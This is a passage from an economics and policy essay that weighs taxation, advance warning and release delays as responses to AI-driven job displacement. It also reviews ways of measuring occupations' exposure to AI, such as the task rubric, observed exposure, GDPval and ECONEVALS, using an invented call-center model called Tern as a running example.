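If the problem is that workers go uncompensated, the government could compensate them without restricting the technology. *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the classic argument for this. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax, and the public wants to move another 1% of their income to the poor. A legislature could do this through a legal rule that wastes resources, or it could keep the efficient rule and raise the tax to 31%. High earners keep 69 cents of each extra dollar either way, so their incentive to work is the same. But the tax avoids the waste, and the government can use the savings to make everyone better off.

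On this argument, a government should let a useful AI model be released, then tax the people who gain and pay the people who lose. Weisbach (2024) adds that when legal rules are used to redistribute, their costs add up while the transfers partly cancel out. Suppose one rule moves $1 billion from customers to workers and wastes $0.2 billion, and another moves $0.9 billion from workers to customers and also wastes $0.2 billion. Together they move $0.1 billion to workers at a cost of $0.4 billion.

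Critics reply that the better policy may never pass. Fennell and McAdams (2016), in *The Distributive Deficit in Law and Economics*, argue that political action takes resources, and that the amount can differ between a tax and a legal rule. If so, the tax is not always the more efficient way to reach the same result. Their argument keeps efficiency as the standard, as a review on Jotwell explains. Liscow, in *Democratic Law and Economics*, argues that Congress redistributes little through taxes because many voters think the poor have not earned free cash and the rich have earned much of their income, and that legal rules should therefore often do more. Raskolnikov, in *Distributional Arguments, in Reverse*, draws on research into trade and immigration to challenge the view that regulators should consider only efficiency.

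In *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, Klinova and Bell doubt that there will always be enough to redistribute. Some automation replaces workers while barely raising productivity, so the winners gain little that a government could tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue for taxing automation on similar grounds, since automating tasks that firms find barely worth automating displaces people for small productivity gains. Automation also destroys livelihoods around the world, as Klinova and Bell note, and revenue from an American tax is unlikely to reach a call-center agent in Manila.

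These replies weaken the rule that redistribution belongs only in the tax system, but they don't show that delaying a release would redistribute well. A legislature that won't pay displaced workers may also be unwilling to keep a popular product off the market for their sake.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument also fits displaced workers imperfectly, because it mainly concerns redistribution between rich and poor. A call-center agent and a nurse may both earn $50,000, and an income tax treats them alike even if AI threatens only the agent. Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that payments aimed at the affected workers would be better than a tax on technology. But it is hard to tell people who lost work to a new technology from those who lost it in the ordinary course of business. An assessment that named the occupations at risk could make such payments easier to target. Kaplow and Shavell wrote that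 analyzing who gains and loses may be important, because people who design taxes need to know about effects they would otherwise miss. This supports publishing an economic assessment even if it should never affect the release.

### Slowing the technology or steering it

Lehr and Restrepo distinguish taxing the use of a new technology from slowing its progress. Suppose a program does a job for $60 that a worker does for $100. With a $10 tax, firms pay $70, and the government can give the $10 to households. If slower progress instead means that the program costs $70 to run, firms also pay $70, but the extra $10 is used up in running it. Both policies relieve some of the pressure on wages, but slower progress wastes resources on every job the program does.

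Their estimates for routine jobs justify a temporary tax of 7.5% to 10% in the first decade, fading afterward. They find no gain from slower technological progress, even when the government imposes no tax. Delaying a release is more like slowing progress than like a tax, because it withholds a model's most valuable uses along with its marginal ones and raises no revenue.

A delay of a few months is also very short compared with the adjustment these theories describe. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in routine jobs after ten years, and fewer than one in 100 would leave during a three-month delay. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, similarly favor a tax that lasts until the current routine workers retire. The theory of gradual automation therefore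 supports a long, temporary tax on everyone's use of AI better than it supports holding back one company's model.

Another possibility is to change what developers build. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) argues that guiding innovation towards products that raise the demand for labor is worth more when safety nets are less efficient. For example, suppose invention A would raise total income by $10 billion but cut wages by $4 billion, while invention B would raise total income by $8 billion, including $2 billion in higher wages. If redistribution is free, A is better, because the government can give workers the $6 billion difference in wages and still leave everyone else $2 billion better off than under B. But if each dollar that reaches workers costs taxpayers an extra 50 cents, the transfer wastes $3 billion, and A's net gain falls to $7 billion, which is less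 than B's. B is better whenever the waste exceeds about 33 cents per dollar.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering rise at first as technology reduces the value of labor, but decline beyond a critical point, where the best policy shifts towards redistribution. If machines could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, slightly higher wages would no longer be enough to support a family.

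Steering AI toward helping workers also has to begin well before release. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts autonomous vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. Companies choose which kind of product to build at the planning stage. Korinek suggests that agencies could require applicants for public research money to assess the likely effects on workers. Once a general model is ready for release, its developer can still change its price, its built-in tools and how it is sold, but customers will decide whether to use it to assist workers or replace them.

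### What a warning can achieve

The best evidence that advance knowledge helps workers comes from Sweden, where collective agreements give people over 55 a longer notice period before a layoff. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) compared workers just above and just below that age. The older group spent less time out of work and moved into better-paid jobs. Each additional month of notice raised later wages by 1.7%. Larger severance payments had no such effect and kept people out of work longer, so the warning itself seems to have helped. By the study's estimates, people search 12% to 25% more effectively while they still have a job.

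Notice of layoffs also has costs. Workers' productivity fell by about a third when they learned they would lose their jobs, and employers kept some people longer than was efficient. The gains in production were worth 1.2 months of earnings per worker, but only about 0.3 months remained after subtracting these costs.

This evidence supports advance warning in general, but a forecast about AI would be a much weaker warning. The Swedish workers knew that their own jobs were ending, while bookkeepers would learn from a forecast only that some of them might lose work. A bookkeeper who likes the job might sensibly ignore it. The forecast would probably be more useful to colleges deciding how many bookkeepers to train, or to a state agency deciding where to hire job counselors. In Levy Yeyati's model, such preparation is valuable because more capacity shortens the queue for everyone. Retraining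 has a mixed record, though, and Anthropic's review of the evidence favors short programs tied to particular employers over traditional government courses.

A public forecast could even speed up the job losses it predicts. If Tern's developer announces that its model will cut call-center employment by 6%, call-center managers may treat the figure as an official-looking estimate of how much labor they could save, and as a recommendation to cut staff.

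### What the developer knows

Before release, the developer knows best what a model can do, what it costs to run and when customers will be able to buy it, but it may have little reason to share this. In the Swedish study's theoretical model, no employer warns its workers voluntarily, because the employer bears the whole cost of a warning and the workers get the benefit. Similarly, a developer that publishes an alarming forecast may attract bad publicity or new regulation, while other people benefit from the information. This is a reason to require disclosure. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI has promised to publish job-impact analysis without a legal duty.

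But a developer can know its model well without knowing the model's effect on jobs. Korinek's article lists what determines whether an innovation helps workers: whether it makes them more productive or replaces them, how much of the value it creates goes to labor, how much more customers buy when prices fall, and how well paid the affected workers already are. A developer can test which of a worker's tasks its model can do, but has no special knowledge of how many more legal contracts people will want if contracts become cheaper.

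Klinova and Bell would require AI companies to measure and disclose how many jobs they create, eliminate, improve or make worse. Regulators could then reward or tax the companies, which might set targets and adjust planned products to meet them. To measure these effects well, a developer would need hiring and wage records from thousands of customers, and an estimate of what those customers would have done without its model. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's data cannot show all of AI's effects, and wants a small government unit to track them across the economy. It would probably be most sensible for the developer to provide test results, prices and early usage data, and for an independent body with access to employment records to make the forecast.

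### An invented example: notice against delay

Suppose that Tern's release will displace 100,000 call-center agents and cost each of them $60,000 over the following years, or $6 billion in total. A public forecast would let some of them find other work before their employers install Tern, and would give local agencies time to prepare. Suppose this reduces the loss by a tenth, or $0.6 billion, after paying for the extra help. If the forecast costs $5 million to produce, publishing it is worthwhile.

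Now suppose a regulator makes Tern's developer delay the release by three months so that the agents get the same warning. Tern is worth $4 billion a year more to its customers and developer than existing software. The delay therefore costs them $1 billion and saves the agents $0.6 billion, so it fails the test.

The result can change if the assumptions do. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

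| Assumption | In the example | Delay breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss that a warning prevents | 10% | about 17% |
| Agents displaced | 100,000 | about 167,000 |
| Loss per agent | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Tern's value per year | $4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Length of the delay, with the same benefit | 3 months | 1.8 months |

The loss per agent could easily be large enough to reverse the result. Levy Yeyati's figure, which includes the cost to other people looking for work, is 2.51 years of earnings, or about $150,000 per agent if the agents earn $60,000 a year. A warning that prevented a tenth of the loss across all the agents would save $1.5 billion, which would make the three-month delay worth its cost.

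Agents can usually get the warning without a delay to the release, although the calculation so far is based on the opposite assumption. Firms need time to buy, test and install new software, so a forecast published on the day of release would still reach most agents before their employers acted on it. Delaying the release would then add almost nothing to the warning. It would cost $1 billion and postpone the remaining $5.4 billion of losses by three months, which is worth about $54 million at 4% interest. The case for delay is much stronger if firms can replace their staff within days of a release.

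Competition reduces both the cost and the benefit of a delay. Suppose rivals sell a similar model to three-quarters of Tern's customers during the delay. The public then loses only $0.25 billion of Tern's value, but three-quarters of the agents lose their jobs on the original schedule, so the delay saves only $0.15 billion. The delay still costs more than it saves, and Tern's developer may permanently lose customers. A rule that delayed every comparable model would avoid this problem, but the public would again lose the full $1 billion.

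Some people would reject the test because it counts a dollar lost by a laid-off agent the same as a dollar gained by a telephone company. If each dollar saved for an agent counted for more than $1.67, the delay would pass. But Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies too. The government could release Tern on time and pay each agent $6,000, which would help the agents as much as the delay would. This would cost less than the delay unless raising the money wasted more than 67 cents for every dollar paid out.

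Publishing the forecast is cheap, but it can also fail, because it helps people only if forecasts are right often enough to be worth acting on. The assumption that it prevents a tenth of the loss is optimistic. For a worker earning $60,000 a year, the Swedish gain of 1.2 months' earnings is also $6,000, but those workers received definite, personal notice. After costs, the Swedish gain was 0.3 months, which would be $1,500 each, or $0.15 billion in total. If false warnings frightened 60,000 people with safe jobs into retraining at $10,000 each, they would lose $0.6 billion, which would cancel the entire benefit in the original example.

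## How exposure to AI is measured

To forecast how Tern will affect call-center jobs, an assessor first needs to know which tasks in those jobs Tern can do. Economists list the tasks in each occupation, decide which ones AI could speed up or perform, and add up the results to get the occupation's exposure. Exposure does not show whether jobs will be lost. Most economists use the task list in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Version 30.2 has 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations.

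Researchers can assess each task's exposure to AI by judging what AI could do, looking up what people already do with it, having professionals grade samples of its work, or simulating a worker who uses it. Before releasing a model, a developer could do all of these except look up how people use it.

### The task rubric

The best-known measure is a scoring guide from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. It scores 0.5 if the model could do so only with extra tools, such as software that searches a company's records, and 0 if the model could not do so even with those tools. For example, authorizing drug refills scores 1. Answering a customer's question about a bill would probably score 0.5, because the model would need access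 to the customer's account.

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks more weight than supplementary ones. Later researchers have tried to estimate how much time workers spend on each task, which can greatly change an individual occupation's score. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), 37% of an actuary's tasks are highly exposed, but those tasks take up 89% of an actuary's time.

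A developer could easily apply the rubric before release, because raters need only a description of the model. Most studies still use ratings that GPT-4 produced in 2023 for a model that could read at most 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing of recent events. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rewrote the rubric for a system that can browse the web, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets with the worker's own passwords, and had seven language models rate every task in O*NET. Tern's developer could do the same with a description of Tern.

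But the ratings would then be only as accurate as the description. If Tern and a rival product are both described as able to "answer billing questions using account records", they get the same score, even if Tern is right twice as often. The rubric can show which occupations a type of AI might affect, but it shows little about how much one particular model would add to that effect.

### Observed exposure

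In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a stricter measure, called observed exposure, in *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). The measure counts a task only if AI could speed it up, according to the rubric, and people already use Claude for it at work.

Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula from Anthropic's appendix. A task must have a rubric score of at least 0.5 and at least 100 recorded uses, which is about 0.0025% of the traffic in the sample. Otherwise its score is zero. If it passes both tests, its score is:

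0.5 + 0.5 × (the share of its use that is automated)

Use is automated when a person hands the task over to Claude, and assisted when the two work on it together. Anthropic also treats as automated all use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. Suppose people bring a task to Claude 600 times in the chat app, 180 of them automated, and companies send it another 400 times through the API. The automated share is then 580 out of 1,000, or 58%, and the task scores 0.79.

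A hypothetical insurance clerk with four tasks shows how the two measures differ. People use Claude to automate the data entry and to help with the letters, but not for the clerk's other tasks.

| Task | Share of time | Rubric score | Use of Claude | Adds to rubric total | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims in a database | 40% | 1 | Automated | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Writing to customers | 25% | 1 | Assisted | 0.25 | 0.125 |
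| Checking claims against policy records | 20% | 0.5 | None | 0.10 | 0 |
| Inspecting damaged goods | 15% | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.75 | 0.525 |

The clerk's exposure is 0.75 under the rubric and 0.525 under Anthropic's measure. Just over half the gap comes from the letters, which get half weight under Anthropic's measure because people still do part of the writing. The rest comes from the policy checks, which AI could speed up with the right software but nobody has given to Claude.

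Observed exposure can be higher than the rubric score. Anthropic's formula uses the rubric only to determine whether a task qualifies, so a rubric score of 0.5 does not reduce a qualifying task's weight. If companies automated the data entry, the letters and the policy checks, the clerk's observed exposure would be 0.85, above the rubric score of 0.75.

Observed exposure is usually much lower than the rubric's estimates. In computer and mathematical jobs, the rubric covers 94% of the work, while Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, worked in occupations that scored zero.

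A low score may simply mean that people in the occupation use other products. Lawyers, for example, often use specialized legal software, which Anthropic's records do not cover. Steele and Cruz therefore built a similar measure that also includes ChatGPT data (*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, 2026).

An unreleased model has no users, so its developer can only extrapolate from the use of earlier models. The insurance clerk's observed exposure would stay at 0.525 if people used the new model exactly as they used the old one, and would rise to 0.85 if they automated everything that qualifies. The formula doesn't help the developer predict where between the two the figure will fall. Inspecting damaged goods would score zero even if the new model could assess damage perfectly from photographs, because the 2023 rubric rating excludes it. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that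 these ratings could be updated.

The developer can test one part of the extrapolation. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 adjusted its figures to account for how often Claude succeeds at each task, and found that success becomes less common as tasks get longer. Before a release, the developer could give the new model the same kinds of task and see how much more often it succeeds. This would show where existing uses are likely to become more reliable, but not which new uses people will find. Those new uses may matter most when a model is much better than its predecessors.

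### Grading samples of work

Another approach is to have a model do real work tasks and ask professionals to grade the results. The best-known test of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 and describes in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). OpenAI chose the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each, it picked the occupations with the largest total pay, leaving out those that mostly involve physical work. This produced 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, customer service representatives and film editors.

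Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and OpenAI made 220 of them public. The model receives a request and any files it needs, and has to produce work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. A professional from the same occupation then compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of tasks on which its work is judged at least as good as the expert's.

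Scores on GDPval rose quickly. When OpenAI published the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the experts on just under half of the tasks. According to Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context*, OpenAI's own models rose from 12.4% with GPT-4o to 38.8% with GPT-5 and 70.9% with GPT-5.2, and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74.1%. The GPT-5.2 scores are about a year old, and today's models would almost certainly do better. By August 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing scores on its own version of GDPval, which *WorkGenesis* (2026) used to compare models. These scores are Elo ratings, which measure which model tends to beat which, but not how often a model matches a professional.

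A developer has time to run GDPval before a release, even if it gives outside testers less than three weeks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewing a model's work on one task took 109 minutes on average. At that rate, reviewing the 220 public tasks would take about 400 hours, or about nine hours per grader if split among 44 graders, one for each occupation.

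An AI grader would be faster but less accurate. OpenAI built one and judged it not reliable enough to replace the experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Google's Gemini as the judge, and Gemini's judgments matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. The sample is small, but a disagreement rate of more than a quarter could easily hide the difference between two good models.

GDPval also has too few tasks per occupation to measure a model's performance in any one of them precisely. If a model's work is good enough on 21 of the 30 customer service tasks, its score is 70%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With the five public tasks, the margin is about 40 points. Tern's developer could use GDPval to show that Tern is broadly capable, but would need hundreds of call-center tasks to show that Tern is slightly better than a rival at answering calls.

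The tasks are also neater than most real work. The model gets clear instructions and all the necessary files, and has one attempt. OpenAI points out that a lawyer may have to talk to the client before finding out that a brief is needed.

OpenAI found that models complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster than experts and at about a hundredth of the cost, but these figures exclude the time people spend checking and correcting the results. Suppose an analyst who needs six hours to write a report has a model write it, spends 109 minutes checking it, and rewrites it from scratch if it is worse than a professional's work. On average, the analyst saves about 9% of the time with GPT-5, which scored 38.8%, and about 41% with GPT-5.2, which scored 70.9%. The improvement is large, but both savings are far below the 99% that "100 times faster" suggests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reasonably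 concludes that the rise in GDPval scores is more informative than their level.

### Simulating a worker

GDPval covers fewer than 5% of American occupations. Wan and colleagues created ECONEVALS in 2026 to cover nearly all of them at much lower cost. It consists of a set of benchmarks and a new way to estimate exposure.

The benchmarks began with about 4.5 million public conversations between people and chatbots. Language models matched these to the 2,087 "detailed work activities" in O*NET, such as writing computer code. Only 143 activities had at least 50 suitable conversations. For other work, a language model played the part of a worker and invented realistic requests, which a stronger model checked. To score a model, another language model compares its answers with those of an older reference model.

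Wan and colleagues estimate that writing questions in this way for 43 of GDPval's occupations cost less than $1,000, while GDPval's own questions cost more than $500,000. The GDPval figure is rough. It assumes that professionals reviewed each task five times, for 109 minutes each time, at the usual wage for their occupation, which comes to about 12,000 hours at $47 an hour. The true cost was probably higher, because the calculation leaves out the time experts spent writing the tasks. But the 109 minutes comes from grading models' answers, not reviewing questions, and Wan and colleagues have only low to medium confidence in the result.

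The cheap benchmarks are useful because they rank models in a similar order to GDPval, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. But they mostly test answers to a single request, while GDPval tests finished pieces of work, and Wan and colleagues consider GDPval's questions better.

The exposure estimate comes from a simulated interview about each task:

1. A language model takes the role of a worker, with a job title, an employer and some years of experience.
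2. It describes the task, breaks it into steps and estimates how many minutes each step takes.
3. It reads a request that such a worker might send to a chatbot, along with a chatbot's reply.
4. It goes back through the steps and estimates how many minutes a chatbot of that ability would save on each.

A filter then removes steps that do not belong to the task. The researchers run the simulation three times and take the middle estimate. In one interview about a programming task, the simulated worker listed eight steps totaling 290 minutes before filtering and estimated that a chatbot would save 115 minutes, or 40%.

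Using a simulation that breaks tasks into steps, Wan and colleagues found that in 46.6% of occupations, AI could cut the time needed for at least half of the tasks by 25% or more. An updated version of the task rubric put the figure at 68.7%. The difference comes partly from practical obstacles that are easier to see in the individual steps. For a restaurant host who takes reservations, the rubric predicts that AI would save 80% to 100% of the time. The simulation predicts less than 25%, because a chatbot without a connection to the restaurant's booking system can't update the waiting list or call customers back.

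ECONEVALS suits pre-release assessment better than the rubric because it uses a model's actual replies. An assessor could put Tern's replies into the third step, then repeat the interviews with replies from the best product already on sale. The difference in minutes saved would directly estimate what Tern adds, at least in exposure. The assessor should compare the minutes saved, not the number of tasks above the 25% threshold. If the older product saves 24% of the time on a task and Tern saves 26%, the task newly counts as exposed even though the savings differ by only two percentage points.

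The estimated minutes are the method's weak point because the language model simulating the worker makes them up. It may describe a host's tasks accurately but give the wrong time for them on a busy Saturday. The method also covers only chatbots, not agents that operate a company's software on their own. It therefore probably understates what the strongest models could do by late 2026, especially where access to company systems is the main obstacle.

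### How much the measures disagree

Steele and Cruz compared six existing measures with their own and found large differences in which occupations appeared most exposed, so they averaged five of them. Averaging reduces the influence of any one mistake, but the five measures estimate different things. For example, one compares job tasks with the text of AI patents, and another starts from ratings of the abilities a job requires. A student might still use the average as a rough guide, but an assessor could not say what it means for a particular model.

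Even a single measure can give very different totals depending on how it scores tasks that need extra software. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric gives these tasks 0.5, but they could have chosen another number. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated how many Americans work in occupations with exposure above 0.5, using both the 2023 ratings and their own newer ones.

| Score for tasks that need extra tools | Workers, 2023 ratings | Workers, newer ratings |
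|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The right row depends on whether the assessor wants to know what a model could do on the day of release or after companies have spent a few years building software around it, so more data on AI cannot settle the question. An assessment that gave only one of these totals would be misleading. If a policy had a threshold of, say, 40 million exposed workers, whether it took effect would depend mainly on which row the assessor chose, and few people would have noticed that choice.

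The order of occupations is more stable. The 2023 ratings and the newer ones rank occupations very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Massenkoff and McCrory also found that varying their own formula hardly changed the ranking. But the ratings of some occupations changed a lot. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 in the newer ratings, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Assessors could probably say with some confidence that a model will affect office work more than construction, but they should be much more careful about naming individual occupations.

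### Can a language model judge exposure?

Most of these measures depend on labels assigned by a language model, and this has drawn criticism. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, changed the labels of more than 20% of tasks. When the models were also given news articles, research summaries and facts about the workplace, the figure fell below 1.6%.

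Consistent labels can still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Mouchel and colleagues therefore also looked at tasks where the labels made with and without evidence differed. Human and AI judges preferred the label made with evidence in more than 72% of these cases. But this still compares opinions, because nobody timed people doing the tasks with and without AI.

Mouchel and colleagues were more cautious in their later study. They set aside the comparisons by judges that they had run while developing the new index, because those comparisons used selected examples. They also found that evidence mainly lowered the scores and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. With the same models and tasks, adding evidence and a step-by-step procedure cut the estimated number of workers in highly exposed occupations from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The lower estimate may well be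 closer to the truth, but the 30 million difference came from a change in the instructions, not in AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared these ratings with records of actual use and found that 97% of the tasks they saw in Claude's records had a rubric score of at least 0.5. This suggests that the rubric is good at identifying work that AI can't speed up. But comparing the rubric with observed exposure makes the rubric look better than it is, because a task with a rubric score of zero can't have any observed exposure, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) warns for the same reason against treating Anthropic's measure as independent evidence of adoption.

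The rubric does much worse among the tasks it rates above zero. Suppose we pick one of these tasks that counts as used in Anthropic's data and one that does not. Mouchel and colleagues calculate that the used task has the higher rubric score about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their newer ratings reach 64% to 67%, which is better but still leaves a lot of room for error.

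### Can a benchmark predict performance at work?

Tests of actual work avoid some of these problems because they measure what a model produced, but their results depend heavily on which work the testers choose and how strictly they grade it. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 versions of leading models on professional spreadsheets in September 2026. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median was 19.3%. These models were mostly much newer than GPT-5.2, which had matched or beaten experts on 70.9% of GDPval's tasks. The two results are compatible because GDP.xlsx counts passes, while GDPval compares the model's work with a person's. But a reader who saw only one of them would get a very different idea of how close AI is to doing an accountant's job.

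An overall score can also hide differences that matter to an employer. In the first GDPval results, OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as finding specialist knowledge. A design studio and a tax office could reasonably prefer different models, whichever scored higher overall. Wan and colleagues found that the gap between the models they tested tended to be widest for instructing and advising people, and narrowest for checking work and keeping records.

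This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to estimate a model's marginal effect from benchmarks. Suppose two models score the same on an index that combines many benchmarks, but one does 80% of a call center's real tasks well enough and the other only 60%. An assessor with only the index would conclude that either model would add almost nothing once the other was available, which would be wrong for that call center.

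Tern's developer could reduce this problem by testing Tern against the best products already on sale, using real work from several call centers and having the centers' staff grade the results. This would cost more than running a standard benchmark and would cover only one occupation. But for a product with a clear purpose, it would probably show what the release adds better than any of the general measures. A general model is harder to test this way, because its developer could easily miss the occupation that the model changes most.

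## Why exposure does not give a jobs forecast

Suppose Tern's developer runs a careful test with several call centers and finds that agents using Tern need 30% less time per call than agents using the best software already on sale. This doesn't show how many agents will lose their jobs. An assessor also has to estimate how well Tern works on an ordinary day, how many call centers will adopt it and how they will reorganize the work. The assessor then has to estimate the demand for cheaper phone support, the new work that may appear, and the effects on the rest of the economy. Manning, who helped design the best-known exposure rubric, warns in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* that exposure scores cannot directly predict wages or employment.

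### From a test to everyday use

AI tends to help less in real workplaces than in controlled studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review in which productivity gains usually ranged from 20% to 60% in controlled studies, but from 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. An assessor might therefore reduce Tern's 30% to 24% to allow for out-of-date customer records and agents who ignore the software.

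Adoption is harder to predict, partly because nobody measures it well. Lee (2026), in *Position*, contrasts AI with industrial robots, which researchers can count and sort by function. The same chat model may write code in one office and answer complaints in another, and companies' records of its use are often private or incomplete. Government employment statistics arrive late and contain little detail about tasks.

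Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, which makes past adoption a poor guide to its effect on jobs. Suppose the call centers that can't find enough staff buy Tern first. Their headcount may keep falling because agents leave and nobody applies to replace them, but a simple comparison with other call centers would make Tern look like the cause. Lee calls this reverse causality, since labor shortages can lead firms to invest in AI. Researchers could avoid the problem if a developer let them decide which firms got early access.

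Even a good estimate soon goes out of date. A link between test scores and jobs that held for chatbots may not hold for agents that operate a company's software.

### How firms reorganize jobs

Two jobs with the same exposure to AI can have opposite outcomes. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains this with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In the model, output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole result.

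A job might have four equally important tasks. AI takes over two of them at 80% of the worker's old quality, and the worker now has twice as long for the other two. If that doubles their quality, output becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2, or 2.56 times what it was. Doubling is a generous assumption, since a call-centre agent who spends twice as long on a call rarely handles it twice as well. Under that assumption, the worker becomes more valuable, and pay may rise. But if the job had consisted only of the two automated tasks, it would have disappeared.

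Employers also have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. A firm that spends $10 million to automate the last human task in a job saves the workers' entire salaries, but if 19 other tasks remain, it still needs the workers. The essay therefore suggests worrying more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, whose exposure is much higher.

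The order of tasks also affects how much of the work AI does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, a person has to check only the report. If the steps that suit AI were scattered among steps that need a person, someone would have to check each one. In documented business processes, Demirer and colleagues found that AI does less of the work when the exposed steps are scattered, even if their share is the same. An exposure score is an average across tasks, so it doesn't reflect their order.

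Reorganizing work takes time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI capabilities. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If they are right, a model's release date is a poor guide to when jobs will change.

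Their argument is stronger for changes that need a new workflow than for hiring, because a manager can leave a junior post empty right away. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that personnel executives see AI's effects mainly in merged roles and avoided hiring. Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, found falling entry-level employment in exposed jobs, and Fortune (2026) reported that the effect grew by about half a percentage point a month through April 2026. That steady growth looks more like gradual adoption than jumps when new models came out.

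### Demand for the cheaper output

Even if every call center adopts Tern, employment may rise or fall. The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. A simple model gives the effect on jobs in four steps:

1. AI multiplies output per worker by G, so each unit of output needs 1/G as much labor as before.
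2. The price falls in proportion, to 1/G of its old level.
3. Demand has a constant elasticity e, so customers buy G^e times as much.
4. Employment equals output times labor per unit, so it changes by the factor G^e × 1/G, which is G^(e−1).

If AI cuts the labor time per unit by 25%, G is 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −25% |
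| 0.5 | +15% | −13% |
| 1 | +33% | None |
| 1.5 | +54% | +15% |

The technology is the same in every row, and so is the exposure.

The model assumes that labor is the only cost and that customers get the whole saving. If wages make up only half the price and other costs stay the same, a 25% cut in labor lowers the price by 12.5%. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 8% instead of rising by 15%. Jobs would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.15.

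Another assumption is that the extra output needs as much human labor per unit as the rest. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers can also fill new positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring eliminates more jobs than layoffs do. At an elasticity of 8.0, unemployment barely changes. AI does about a third of the work in both cases. These elasticities aren't directly comparable with those in the simple model, but the simulation shows that growing demand protects people less when AI can do the additional work.

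The simple model also holds wages, incomes and elasticity constant, and assumes that firms cut jobs instead of cutting everyone's hours. Constant elasticity is doubtful for large price falls. People might call a telephone company more often if they never had to wait, but they would soon have no more questions to ask.

### New tasks and the wider economy

New technology creates work that no list of current tasks contains. The Carnegie Endowment notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. New technology can also threaten jobs that seemed safe. Manning points out that electric light replaced the whole way of lighting a street, rather than helping anyone light gas lamps faster. According to *Predicting AI job exposure*, someone calculating taxi drivers' exposure to smartphones in 2005 might have predicted more efficient dispatching, but probably not Uber.

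Effects also spread between occupations. Companies that save money on phone support can spend it elsewhere, which creates other jobs. Support workers who lose their jobs may apply for work in shops and offices, and push down wages there. An assessor who adds up separate forecasts for each occupation misses both effects.

Economists have models of the whole labor market, but Lee notes that the results can be very sensitive to assumptions. A newer approach uses language models to simulate workers. One simulation covered 8.4 million people in New York City, with its overall results checked against census and labor statistics. Lee considers the approach useful for testing ideas, but warns that the simulated workers may have the language model's quirks rather than those of real people.

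### OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework

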